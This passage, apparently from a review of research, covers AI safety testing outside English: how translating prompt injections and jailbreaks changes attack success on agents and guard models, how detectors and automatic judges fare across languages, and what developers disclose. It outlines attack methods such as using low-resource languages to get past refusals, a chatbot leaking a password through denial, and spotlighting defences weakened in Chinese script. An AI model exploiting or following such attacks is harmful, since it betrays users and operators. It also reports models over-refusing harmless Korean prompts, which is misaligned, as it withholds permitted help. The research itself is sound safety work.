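In about 60% of the LinguaGuardBench steps, the agent's earlier notes restate the request in English. Translation affected Nemotron Nano 9B, which lost recall, more on those steps (2.2 points of adjusted flips, against 1.2 on the others). TS-Guard and Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that these guards react to a mismatch between an Amharic request and English notes. Translation affected Nemotron 3.5 30B, which overblocked, more on the steps without a restatement (2.8 points against 1.8), as if it treated a non-English request as suspicious in itself.

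They had predicted that changes would concentrate on the steps without a restatement, and they came up with this explanation after seeing the data. If it is right, part of the effect may depend on how they built the test. The recorded agents had worked from English requests, so their notes are in English. An agent that received an Amharic request might keep its notes in Amharic, leaving no mismatch for a guard to react to.

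The changes were also concentrated in a few requests. For "Please show me my unread emails", Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 36% of the steps in English and 93% in Amharic. TS-Guard's rate rose from 12% in English to 92% in Turkish on a request for the best-rated hotel in Paris, but fell from 92% in English to 33% in Swahili on one about a Facebook security code. Long requests that list several tasks were especially prone to large changes like these.

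There are only 58 requests, so a handful like these can move an average by several points. The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 589 recorded runs were independent. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so they relied on two language models to check those translations. They repaired four Amharic requests, including one in which "both lunch and dinner" had become "lunch or dinner".

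### Agents without a guard

How often an attack succeeds also depends on the agent itself. Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, translated 400 tasks from the Agent Security Benchmark into eleven languages and ran an agent on all versions. The benchmark covers planted instructions, poisoned memory and misuse of tools, so its attack success rate measures more than prompt injection. With GPT-5-mini as the agent's model, the rate was 32.7% in English and averaged 47.3% in the other languages.

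None of the eleven is a low-resource language, and the differences among them don't follow the amount of data. Chinese had the highest rate, at 58.7%, while Hebrew, with much less data, had 40.5%. With Qwen2 7B as the agent's model, Chinese had the lowest rate of all twelve languages (44.7%, against 48.2% in English) and German the highest (65.0%). Qwen2 comes from a Chinese company, and Hofman and colleagues attribute the low Chinese rate to the model's strength in Chinese. A language's risk apparently depends more on the model's training than on the language itself.

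The researchers translated the tasks back into English before the agent saw them, to find out how much of the gap came from the language itself. The average attack success rate fell from 47.3% to 40.4%, which closed a little under half of the gap. When the agent could choose whether to translate, the rate was 43.3%.

| Attack success, GPT-5-mini | Original language | Translated back into English |
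|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 58.7% | 35.5% |
| Portuguese | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| Hindi | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Hebrew | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Average of all eleven | 47.3% | 40.4% |

Hofman and colleagues conclude from the remaining 7.7 points that agents have deeper limits in reasoning across languages. That is hard to square with the set-up, since in this condition the agent was working from English text. Two rounds of translation can blur a task or change its tone, and the benchmark has no control with reworded English tasks that would show how much this alone raises the rate. (Native speakers found about 97% of the security tasks they checked still usable, so gross mistranslation is not a likely cause.)

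It is also unclear which side of the exchange the 14.6-point gap applies to. According to the dataset description, the adversarial prompts were left unchanged, but the discussion of results refers to direct translations of English attacks.

Other tests of agents do not show that they are generally less safe outside English. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) studies jailbreaks rather than injections, with users who try to get an agent to do harm over several turns. On its 100-point scale of harmful tasks completed, Gemini 3 Flash scored 47.0 in English, 46.3 in French, 48.7 in Hindi and 46.6 in Telugu. *NameTrap* (2026) tests an attack that plants misleading variable names in code to make a coding agent write insecure software. With the same Qwen model inside six coding agents, the attack's success rate against one, Aider, fell from 56% to 37% when the developer's request was in Traditional Chinese.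 Against the other five, the rate changed less or rose. The software around a model can evidently alter the effect of language.

### Translating the planted text

Google's result seems to contradict *MAPS*. Shi and colleagues generated English triggers (their word for planted instructions) with an automated method that repeatedly rewrites an attack, building on the versions that work. These triggers got Gemini 2.0, without added defences, to leak a passport number. Translating them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese lowered the attack success rate for 74% of the triggers.

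The most successful triggers tended to lose the most effectiveness when translated, and some of the weak ones improved, especially in Chinese. Any rewording could produce this pattern, because a trigger that scores near the top succeeds partly through lucky wording, which translation removes, and one that scores near zero can hardly get worse. Measuring how much of the drop is due to language would require comparing the translations with English paraphrases.

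The finding mostly applies to attackers who tune an injection in English and then translate it. It does not show how well Gemini 2.0 would have resisted triggers tuned in Chinese from the start. Shi and colleagues present the experiment as a baseline, not a systematic study, and all four languages have plenty of data.

Google's result does not really conflict with *MAPS* either. Google translated the planted text but not the user's input, whereas *MAPS* translated at least the user's task. An agent could be easier to mislead when it understands the user's request less well, and harder to mislead when the planted instruction is less clear. The second effect fits with the finding that the elaborate jailbreak templates worked less well in Telugu than in English.

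Shi and colleagues also expect a defence called spotlighting to be weak in Chinese and Japanese, though they did not test this. As they applied it, spotlighting inserts a marker after every eight characters of an incoming email and tells the model to distrust text that contains these markers. They found that it works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction. In Chinese and Japanese, a single character can carry the meaning of a word, so a whole command can fit between two markers.

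### Detectors outside English

Meta tested its Prompt Guard 2 detectors on the same eight languages that Llama Guard supports. The *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* pools the multilingual results into a single AUC for each detector, so good detection in Spanish could hide poor detection in Thai. Those scores are for direct jailbreaks. For planted instructions, Meta reports a test on AgentDojo, an English benchmark of agent tasks, in which the larger detector prevented 81.2% of attacks with a 3% loss in usefulness.

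The card's results suggest that training language may affect how well a detector works across languages. The smaller detector does worse than the larger one on multilingual text but nearly matches it in English, with an AUC of .995 against .998. Meta built the larger detector on a multilingual base model, and the smaller one's base model has no multilingual version. The two also differ in size, but the effect of size alone would probably have shown up in English too.

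Their predecessor, the first Prompt Guard, had erratic accuracy across languages. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GenTel-Safe*, used Google Translate to put attacks into five languages. On attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions, the detector's accuracy ranged from 44.5% in German to 71.0% in Japanese. These figures are now out of date, and they are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the translated tests included harmless prompts. The English test was evenly split between attacks and harmless prompts, and the detector flagged every attack along with nearly every harmless prompt, for an accuracy of 50.3%. If the translated tests were also evenly split, the detector did better in Japanese than in English. If they contained only attacks, it caught all of them in English but missed more than half in German.

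In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) built a prompt-injection detector for English and Bangla. They machine-translated both the attacks and the emails, tables and articles that contain them. Their best version combines a small fine-tuned language model with a much simpler classifier that looks for telltale strings of characters. It has an F1 of 92% and a gap of about 5 points between the two languages, compared with 89% and about 7 points for the language model alone.

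A detector that flags everything would get an F1 of 83% on this test, so 92% is less impressive than it sounds. The 83% assumes five attacks for every two harmless texts, the ratio that fits Muhtadi and Tazwar's scores, although they report a ratio of about ten to one. One of their comparison models, trained only on English, did flag everything, and it received a near-perfect score for parity between the languages because it was equally useless in both. The simple string classifier did surprisingly well by itself, which suggests that the synthetic attacks contain giveaways that real ones would lack.

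They then tried the detector in front of seven chat models. When the detector flags a text, it adds a warning to the model's instructions instead of blocking the text.

| Average attack success | English | Bangla |
|---|---|---|
| Without the detector | 31.1% | 26.0% |
| With the detector | 21.2% | 20.2% |

Without the detector, the attacks worked somewhat less often in Bangla than in English, and the detector reduced their success less there. The difference was largest for Qwen3.5 9B, where attack success fell from 41% to 11% in English but only from 45% to 33% in Bangla. But with the detector, the share of attacked tasks in which this model both resisted the injection and did what the user wanted also fell, from 19% to 2% averaged over the two languages.

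### When attacks are rare

Real inboxes contain far fewer attacks than test sets do. Suppose that there are 225 harmless messages for every attack, that a detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, and that its recall is 90% in English and 60% in another language. In 226,000 messages, 1,000 of them attacks, it would produce these results:

| | English, 90% recall | Other language, 60% recall |
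|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Attacks missed | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| All alarms | 3,150 | 2,850 |
| Precision | 900/3,150 = 29% | 600/2,850 = 21% |

Even in English, about seven in ten alarms are false. In the other language, there are slightly fewer alarms and about eight in ten are false, so someone reviewing them would see little difference. Missed attacks raise no alarm, so the reviewer would not see that there are four times as many of them.

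Muhtadi and Tazwar mention the ratio of 225 to 1 as an estimate for real traffic. Their synthetic data has the reverse ratio, with 225 attacks for each harmless sample, so the estimate is best taken as an illustration. If attacks are rarer than the estimate, precision is even lower.

Some detectors also have false-positive rates above 1%. The published scores for *MIPIAD*'s best version imply a rate of about 11%, so at 225 to 1 only about 3% of its alarms would be real. A false alarm may do little harm if it only adds a warning to the agent's context, but it stops the user's task if it triggers a block.

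### A small body of evidence

Researchers have tested jailbreaks in as many as 78 low-resource languages, on dozens of models, and several teams have repeated the basic experiment. For prompt injection, there is one controlled study of the effect of the user's language, with two low-resource languages and 58 requests; one agent benchmark in eleven well-resourced languages; and one unsystematic test of translated triggers in four languages. Nobody seems to have replicated any of the three.

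Some of the other studies are too small to compare languages. Madhusudhanan (2026), in *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish*, tested eight scenarios on one Indian model, Sarvam-105B. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 16 attempts in English, 1 of 16 in Tamil and 5 of 15 in Tanglish, a mixture of Tamil and English. Even if all the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between English and Tamil about one time in six, and Madhusudhanan warns against ranking the languages. The study did check every prompt by hand, which few others did. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), on attacks that plant false memories in an agent, includes only ten documents in each of 20 languages other than English, among them Amharic, Igbo and Somali.

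Most of the large projects have had aims other than comparing languages. In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those rates are far below the ones in *MAPS*, but the tasks and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison. It is not known whether models this resistant would show a language gap like the one in *MAPS*. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October with 56 handwritten attacks on agents, is entirely in English. None of these studies measures how well a detector catches instructions written in Swahili or Amharic.

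## Tests by native speakers, governments and developers

Machine translation and automatic judges make it easy to test dozens of languages, but a request may lose its harmful meaning in translation, or a judge may mislabel a reply, without anyone noticing. National AI safety institutes, an advocacy group and some academics have had native speakers do more of this work. Their tests are more realistic but smaller, and most cover models that developers have since replaced. For the newest models, outsiders depend largely on what developers choose to publish.

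### A joint test by nine public bodies

In the run-up to February 2025, public bodies, mostly AI safety institutes, from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK jointly tested two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. They tested them in English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Persian, Swahili and Telugu. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results but anonymises the models, so readers cannot tell which did better.

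The full English set had 699 prompts: 251 labelled "jailbreaking", 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated them partly by hand and partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. Annotators decided whether each reply was acceptable (safe and relevant) and whether it was a refusal. An automatic judge also labelled each reply on both points, but the human label counted when the two labels differed.

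The "jailbreaking" prompts differ from the jailbreaks in most other studies. They come from a Meta test set for prompt injection, and many try to make a chatbot break its operator's instructions, for example by revealing a password it was told to keep secret. The testers put the operator's instructions and the user's attack into one message, which probably made it harder for the models to tell which to obey.

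On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. In every language, the share of acceptable replies stayed above 80% for the first model and 60% for the second, and within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Vij and colleagues conclude that safeguards are slightly weaker in languages other than English, including well-resourced ones such as Mandarin and Japanese.

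The gap was much larger for the jailbreaking prompts. In the Japanese team's tests, these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% and 23% of the time. The Korean team found 127 cases in which an attack worked in only one language, 98 in Korean and 29 in English. Chance would almost never produce that split if the models were equally safe in both. Models did about as well in French as in English overall, but 8 to 10 points worse on these attacks.

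One category of prompts can account for most of a language's overall gap. Jailbreaking prompts are 36% of the set (251 of 699). If every prompt counts equally, the first model's 37-point difference in Japanese would by itself lower overall acceptability by about 13 points (0.36 × 37). Results also varied widely by type of attack. In French, both models withstood over 90% of the attacks that disguise words but only 20% of those that manipulate the format of the answer.

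The Canadian team translated only 148 of the prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Persian, and left out the jailbreaking category. Its annotators found that Cantonese did about as well as English, but this result does not cover jailbreaks, the attacks that worked best in other languages.

Some differences favoured other languages over English, most clearly on privacy, where English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Smaller differences can depend on very few replies. On 48 questions about private and sensitive information, the Japanese team reports that 91.7% of one model's replies were acceptable in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one reply (44 against 43). The published results also come from a single run in each language.

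### Where people and the judge disagreed

The automatic judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Persian, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, they disagreed on 5% or less. (These rates seem to include disagreements about what counts as a refusal. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability 97% of the time.)

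A judge can have a low disagreement rate and still miss most unsafe replies. The Japanese team published full counts for 400 replies from each model to the prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property.

| Japanese replies | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable to annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable to annotators and judge | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable to annotators, acceptable to judge | 40 | 19 |

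The judge missed 19 of the 30 Model 2 replies that the annotators found unacceptable (63%), although it disagreed with them on only 19 of all 400 replies (5%). For Model 1, it missed 49% of the unacceptable replies. It never rejected a reply that the annotators accepted, so all its errors lowered the measured rate of unacceptable replies. A study that relied on this judge would have put Model 1's rate at 10% instead of 20%. Researchers can correct for such errors statistically, but they need human labels in each language.

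Most often, the judge accepted a reply because it began with a warning, even though harmful advice followed. In one French test, a chatbot that had to protect a password said it could not reveal the password, but that the password was *not* "Delta012". The password was in fact "Delta012", but the judge marked the secret as safe.

The judge also missed Persian refusals unless they came at the start. Persian replies often gave an explanation before refusing, perhaps because an outright refusal would seem rude. In another case, the judge reached different verdicts on two very similar stories about a gunslinger, one with an Afghan name and the other with a Western one.

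The human labels also have problems. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they looked again. One person annotated all the Persian replies, and another annotated all the Telugu ones. The annotators could also see the judge's verdicts, and they might have disagreed with the judge more often if they hadn't.

Annotators could judge the same prompt under different laws. One prompt asked for help copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, and the Cantonese annotator applied Canadian law, under which the poem had been out of copyright since 2016. Still, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and another language came from real differences in the replies. The rest came from annotators judging similar replies differently.

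### Wrong languages and bad translations

Many replies were not in the user's language. One of the two models answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. One model answered Cantonese prompts in English half the time and in Mandarin 42% of the time, but the Canadian team doesn't say whether it was the same model.

An English refusal counts as acceptable even if the user cannot read it. Such refusals also make the results harder to interpret, because a model that switches to English may be falling back on the language in which it learned to refuse. But switching to English did not always lead to a refusal. When asked in Telugu about running a deepfake advertising campaign without permission, both models replied in English and one listed steps, although both had refused the English version of the request.

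Some of the Telugu text was so garbled that it could be judged safe even though it was not a refusal. According to the Telugu analysis, the models should have answered most of the prompts by saying that they did not understand the language, but they almost never did.

Native speakers did not catch every translation problem either. In Malay, a request to "forge" someone's handwriting became a request to "copy" it, a more neutral word that changed the reply. Many prompts also mixed languages because they contained English names. The Persian prompts were formal, although people often write to chatbots in a substantially different, informal style.

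Marx and Dunaiski let native speakers correct the translations and adapt their conversations to the chatbots' replies. Across English and four African languages, the average attack success rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. Poor machine translation may have hidden some of the models' weakness in the earlier tests, but this may explain only a small part of the increase. The rate for English, which needed no translation, rose by 15 points, compared with an average of 11.5 for the African languages. The native speakers also tested only three of the original seven models, and not Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant.

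### Persian answers about a war

A reply can be weaker in one language than in another and still count as safe. When a prompt in the joint exercise raised the idea of denying girls an education, the English reply strongly condemned it, while the Persian reply disagreed only mildly. Both were acceptable under the guidelines.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found similar differences in newer commercial chatbots. Its *Lost in Translation* (2026) compares the English and Persian answers that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 gave in March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The ADL asked questions that a person exposed to conspiracy theories might ask, and did not try to get around the chatbots' safeguards.

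One question was whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". In English, Gemini identified the word as an antisemitic trope, and in one published reply it refused to answer, citing its safety guidelines. In Persian, it mostly discussed national interests and strategy. The Persian equivalent is a common insult, and ADL suggests that training data contains many more uses of it than criticisms of it.

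In both English and Persian, Grok rejected a claim that Donald Trump was a puppet of the Jews. In English it found "no credible evidence" for the claim, but one Persian reply denied it only "in the strictest sense".

The answers also differed in the information they gave. Several Persian answers, including some from Claude, treated the war as hypothetical, while the English answers gave its start date and the number of American deaths. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, and its Persian answers contained none. Both problems could arise if the chatbots searched the web less often for Persian questions, but the study did not test this. If that is the cause, the fix would have little to do with safety training.

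The study's main strength is that the researchers used the chatbots through ordinary accounts, so the answers reflect what people actually receive from the whole product, including any search tools and filters. The joint exercise tested only the models.

But ADL published no scores, so we can't tell how often each chatbot fell short or how large the gap was. Its staff read the Persian answers in English translations made by Gemini, and a native speaker checked a random sample of 20 and some of the quoted answers. This weakens a study about tone, because translation can easily make a firm statement sound softer. The researchers also knew which answers were originally in Persian and had a view of what a good answer should contain.

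It is unclear how many questions ADL asked. ADL describes asking eight questions ten times in each language on four chatbots, which would make 640 answers. But it reports 800 answers, which would fit ten questions, and one of its tables includes a "Prompt 10".

### What developers disclose

ADL's *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), the press release for the study, calls on companies to audit their safety performance across languages and to be open about how their models handle antisemitic content in each one.

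The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* in 2026. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The document recommends reporting results by language, script, type of harm and disagreement between raters, instead of giving a single overall score. It also recommends validating automatic judges separately for each language.

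The Frontier Model Forum describes safety training outside English as rare and limited to a handful of languages with plenty of data. Tests for advanced cyber and CBRN risks are especially concentrated in English. Testing mostly in English could lead developers to underestimate what a model can do, since some technical knowledge is easier to find in other languages.

No developer can test 7,000 languages in depth, so the Forum suggests thorough tests for a few high-priority languages, basic tests for more, and a minimum level of safety for the rest. It recommends testing for jailbreaks in more languages, because attackers can choose any language, including one that few customers use. It also wants developers to test the model and the finished product separately, since it is still unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, its classifiers or both.

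Qualified testers can be hard to find. A test of biological risks in Hausa, for example, needs people who know both biology and Hausa, and few do. The prompts can also contain dangerous information that could leak through translators or online translation services, and export controls may limit who can handle them. Both are good reasons to keep the prompts secret, but weaker reasons to withhold overall results. The Forum itself favours publishing methods and aggregate results, though its brief contains no results for any company's models.

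Several of the same companies made a public promise about multilingual testing at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, along with the Indian organisations Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

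Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, see the commitments as a clear but non-binding requirement to evaluate models in many languages. The Indian IT ministry describes them more vaguely, as organisations and governments working together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages (quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*). The stated goal is for AI systems to be effective across languages, which is different from refusing harmful requests in all of them.

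The commitments also cover data on how people use AI, and that part seems more specific. Companies are to publish usage findings by the next summit, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. The consultancy expects them to report progress on both parts through existing channels, such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. None of these accounts mentions a duty to publish safety results for each language.

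Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed data from their own tests and to let outsiders test models without facing legal threats. They note that existing access programmes let companies choose who evaluates them.

What developers have published so far varies in both coverage and detail.

| Developer and system | What it tested | Languages | Detail published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Replies to harmful requests | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian | Minimal differences between languages |
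| Anthropic, Claude Code | 720 injection attempts | Not stated | No breakdown by language |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard | Knowledge questions | 14 languages | No direct test of classification |
| Meta, Llama Guard 4 | Classification of replies | English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai | English, and one average for the other seven |
| Google, Gemini 2.0 | Translated injections | German, Spanish, French, Chinese | A baseline experiment, not a systematic study |

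The Claude result comes from a published summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. All seven languages have plenty of data, so the result does not show how the model behaves in Swahili or Amharic. The result concerns single requests. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, also looked about equally safe in every language until Atil and colleagues added a jailbreak template. Anthropic has released stronger models since Mythos Preview, and a result for one model may not hold for the next.

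OpenAI published scores for its open safety classifier on a professionally translated knowledge test. Its *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that these scores do not directly assess how well the model classifies content under a given policy. The distinction matters because Abdullahi and colleagues found that the classifier did much worse in African languages than in English.

They could run that test because OpenAI had released the classifier openly. Companies keep many of their commercial chatbots' filters private, so outside testers can usually test those filters only as part of the finished product. If a harmful request in Yoruba gets through, testers cannot tell whether the filter missed it or the company never applied one to Yoruba.

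## How much of the measured gap is measurement error

A gap in unsafe rates between English and Swahili can come from the chatbot, the translation or the judge, but most studies report one rate per language, which combines all three. Errors in translation and judging can also bias the gap in opposite directions, so a small gap is no more trustworthy than a large one.

### Splitting an unsafe rate into parts

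Max Zhang, Ameen Patel, Sang Truong and Koyejo tried to separate these influences with item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains an exam result by both the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the students are chatbots, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer.

Sixteen commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek answered MultiJail's 315 requests in each of ten languages. Each model ran at up to four settings that control how random its replies are, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, for a total of about 1.9 million replies. The repetition is useful because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, which happened more in the low-resource languages. GPT-5.2 judged the replies.

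The model for the probability of a safe reply is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and

- θ is how safe the chatbot is in general;
- δ is how much safer or less safe this chatbot is in this language than in English;
- β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English;
- γ is how much harder the language makes requests in general;
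- τ is how much harder this particular request is in this language than β and γ predict;
- α is how sharply the request separates safer chatbots from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

For an invented chatbot and request with α = 1, θ = 1, β = −1 and δ = 0, the chance of a safe reply in English is σ(1 − (−1)) = σ(2) ≈ 0.88. In a language with γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.8, it is σ(2 − 1.1) = σ(0.9) ≈ 0.71. With only the language effect, γ, it would be σ(1.7) ≈ 0.85. So about 3.5 points of the 17-point drop come from the language in general and 13.5 from something about this request.

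In a very safe chatbot, with θ = 4, the same shift lowers the chance of a safe reply only from 99.3% to 98.0%. Two chatbots can therefore have equally large language effects in the model but very different gaps in percentage points. The choice of scale also affects rankings, which were already unstable in Migone's comparison of bypass rates. When Koyejo's team ranked the configurations by θ instead of by overall unsafe rate, 43% moved ten or more places.

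The data alone cannot determine how to divide difficulty between γ and τ. If every Swahili request were harder by 0.5, a γ of 0.5 would fit exactly as well as a τ of 0.5 for each request. The team therefore chose 40 "anchor" requests that behaved most alike across languages and assumed that their τ was close to zero. In simulations, this worked well when translation made as many requests easier as harder. It failed when translation made half of all requests harder and none easier, because 60% of the chosen anchors were then among the harder requests. The individual τ values also depend on the reference language. On average, two reference languages had only about 55 of their 100 largest gaps in common.

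With those caveats, language alone predicted whether a reply would be safe only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.53. The full equation without τ reached 0.89, and adding τ raised that to 0.94. However, the test included only commercial models and left out the open models that had the largest gaps in earlier tests.

### Models that are least safe in English

English had the most unsafe replies in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok's, all 4 of DeepSeek's and 2 of Anthropic's 5. Counting each model once, this was true of 6 of 16 models, four of them versions of Grok. English was also the least safe language in the pooled results, largely because of Grok.

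One possible explanation for the gap is that Grok understood less in the other languages. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* argues that open-ended safety tests in general conflate safety with basic failures of grammar. Koyejo's team used GPT-4.1-mini to look for Grok replies that showed a failure to understand the language. It flagged 2.2% of the replies in the three low-resource languages.

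| Grok, all configurations | English | Javanese | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not understand | 0.6% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Unsafe, as measured | 22.0% | 15.4% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Unsafe, after removing blocked and uncomprehending replies | 22.3% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 12.5% |

The correction changes almost nothing, so plain incomprehension can't explain the reversal. Subtler misreadings could still contribute, because the audit counted any reply that engaged with the content as genuine. A reply that mistook a harmful question for a harmless one would usually have been counted as genuine too.

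Most of Grok's gap comes from the versions that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Their unsafe rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali, while the reasoning versions had 10.0% and 6.8%. DeepSeek's reversal is much weaker evidence because its overall unsafe rate was only about 3%, and in a comparison of judge models that rate ranged from 2.0% to 3.6%.

The team then repeated the analysis on XSafety, with fewer configurations and one reply per request. Of the 53 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, the same number as before, and the researchers take this as evidence that the earlier result was not a quirk of MultiJail. However, eight Grok configurations had dropped out of that group and eight from OpenAI had replaced them. So a model really can be least safe in English, but whether it is depends on the requests as well as the model, and nobody has yet explained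 the mechanism.

### Mistranslations, harmless requests and judges

The prompt-specific gaps were most common in the two languages with the least data. With the anchors excluded, 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than expected from the general effect of the language. In the other seven languages, including Bengali, the share was between 17% and 27%.

Bad translation is the most obvious possible source of measurement error. Automatic measures of translation quality had a correlation of only about −0.10 with τ, which means they account for about 1% of the variation in τ (0.10² = 0.01).

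Bad translations were rare. Native speakers rated all 945 requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found 40 (4%) to be poor or unintelligible. The average τ was 0.58 for those and 0.13 for the good translations. That difference is large, but it does not explain why τ varies so much among the other 96%.

The 1% is probably somewhat too low, because the automatic measures agreed only weakly with the native speakers, and noise in a measure weakens its correlations. However, the native speakers' own ratings correlated even less with τ. A bigger problem is that no native speaker rated the Swahili or Javanese translations, where the gaps were most common.

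Severe mistranslations explain some of the most extreme cases. A request about hot-wiring a car became one about *warming* a car in Bengali, and a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling medicine. If a model answers the milder question, its answer can still be labelled unsafe, which inflates the gap. Six of the 50 most extreme cases had translations this bad, compared with about two expected by chance.

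Outliers like these can distort conclusions about the whole set. Koyejo's team reports larger gaps for physical harms, most of all theft, than for abstract ones such as discrimination. Among the 100 largest gaps, theft has an average τ of 4.0, but at least 8 of the 18 theft cases come from the hot-wiring request, with values from 2.4 to 8.6. Without those eight, the average for theft is about 2.1, no higher than the 2.2 for discrimination.

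Even an accurately translated request can be a poor fit for the target culture. Native speakers found a cultural mismatch, such as a mention of the FBI or of US social security numbers, in 12 of 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme gaps. With so few cases, cultural mismatch is only a plausible contributor. Tokenisation seems even less likely to explain the gap. The increase in a request's token count had almost no correlation with its τ (0.01), though any effect that a language's tokenisation has on all requests alike would show up in γ.

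MultiJail also contains requests that are hardly harmful. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 (14%) as benign or mostly harmless from their wording, and one asks how to stop criminals from using a stolen card number. If such requests never drew an unsafe reply, the true unsafe rate on the other 270 would be 315/270 ≈ 1.17 times the published rate in every language. They would therefore make models look slightly too safe without changing the ratio between languages. The team found no link between these ratings and τ.

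Errors by the judge model are harder to rule out. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of 300 replies, but there were only 30 replies per language, and the evaluators relied on Google Translate for six of the ten languages. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.96 in English and about 0.73 in Bengali, Javanese and Chinese. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised GPT-4o-mini's unsafe rate from 6.6% to 9.7%. A difference of two or three points between languages could therefore come from a judge that is stricter in one of them, but Grok's ten-point difference between English and Bengali is too large to explain this way.

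### Changing the language without changing the country

Translating a question about an American military base into Korean changes the language but keeps the American setting. Localising it for Korea changes both, so a difference in the replies could come from either.

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) vary the two separately in *ROK-FORTRESS*. The team, from the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, made four versions of 670 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism, crime and sensitive military information.

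| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | Original | Rewritten for Korea |
| Korean | Translated | Rewritten for Korea and translated |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of language, and comparing the columns gives the effect of the national setting. Korean speakers replaced each American agency, place or person with a comparable Korean one. Another 565 prompts had no national setting, so they have only an English and a Korean version. Each prompt comes with up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful details in the reply. The harm score is the weighted percentage of questions answered "yes", and a refusal scores 0.

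Across 14 models, switching from English to Korean *lowered* the harm score by about 10 points on average, and switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a detailed answer about getting an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused the same request about Incheon, citing local law. For two of the Korean models, the language effect was significantly smaller in a Korean setting, so a gap measured with translated American prompts would have been wrong for prompts set in Korea.

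*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that literal translations and locally adapted prompts in the same language produce similar internal states in models, and that these states are only weakly connected to the ones that mark harm in English.

Korean may look safer partly because red-teamers had refined the prompts in English, mostly against American models, until they worked. Translation can spoil such carefully tuned wording. To test this, Lee and colleagues removed the role-play and other tricks, leaving one or two sentences that simply ask for the harmful thing. The five closed models still complied less often in Korean than in English, by 4.5 percentage points, but the five open models from outside Korea now complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points. The same benchmark can therefore show an open model to be safer or less safe in Korean, depending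 on how the attacker words the request.

Some of the remaining safety advantage in Korean reflects a general tendency to refuse. Each adversarial prompt has a harmless counterpart, and the models also refused more of these in Korean.

| Harmless prompts refused | Closed models | Open models |
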